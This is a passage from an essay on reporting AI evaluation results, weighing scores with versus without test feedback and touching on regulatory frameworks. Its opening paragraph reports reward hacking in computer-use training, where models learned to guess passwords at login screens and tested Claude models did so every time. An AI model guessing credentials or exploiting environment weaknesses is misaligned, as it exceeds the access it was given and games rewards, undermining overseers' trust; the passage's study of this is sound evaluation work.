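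Computer-use training had a more serious problem. Some tasks began at a login screen but gave the model no password, so training rewarded it for guessing common ones. When Anthropic tested Claude models on similar tasks that had not been part of training, every model tried to guess the login details every time. About half of the computer-use environments rewarded some form of hacking or made it possible. Anthropic had checked them with older models, which were not capable enough to find the weaknesses. Readers of a removal test on this kind of task would need to know this history before interpreting a drop in score as lost skill.

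### One condition or both

A developer could publish only the score for the condition that users will face, since testing a second condition roughly doubles the number of runs. A single score is also clearer, because readers tend to remember the highest number in a table. If a company reports 80% with tests and 45% without them, customers who have no tests may still expect 80%.

But users work under different conditions. One customer of the invented model may have a thorough test suite and get close to 80%, while another gets 45%. People assessing risk may also need a different score from the one ordinary customers need. Someone trying to exploit a browser can build a script that checks each attempt, so the score with feedback better indicates what a determined attacker could achieve. Anthropic follows this reasoning when it reports cyber results for Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off, although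 most people will use Fable.

Publishing only the score with feedback is worse than either choice, and METR's findings in the Fable 5.1 card suggest why. METR judged Mythos 5.1 especially strong at tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of objective feedback, such as a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. The model was below expert level on two tasks that require more judgement. METR suspects that much real AI research gets sparser and more expensive feedback than evaluations usually provide. The tasks differed in more than their feedback, so this was not a removal test, and METR thought it plausible that training had specifically targeted tasks like the contest. Still, if METR is right, scores on feedback-rich tasks will overstate how useful the model is for much real AI research.

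On balance, developers should publish results from both arms, with the one that matches ordinary use first and clearly labelled. This often takes little extra work, because a developer that trained with feedback has probably already measured performance with it. Testing the starting model takes more evaluation runs but no more training, since the developer already has the checkpoint. A developer can reasonably leave out the matched control because of its cost, as long as it states in the card that the forgone gain is unknown.

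### Where regulation comes in

Developers also report on evaluations to comply with regulation. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks under regimes including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for a hypothetical developer. It has sections on choosing suitable evaluations, running them rigorously, and writing and updating reports on each model. It covers catastrophic risk, so a 13-point forgone gain on everyday programming would probably fall outside it. A removal gap on a cyber evaluation is more likely to belong there. If a model can complete an attack only with a verifier's feedback on its errors, the risk depends partly on how easily an attacker could build that verifier.
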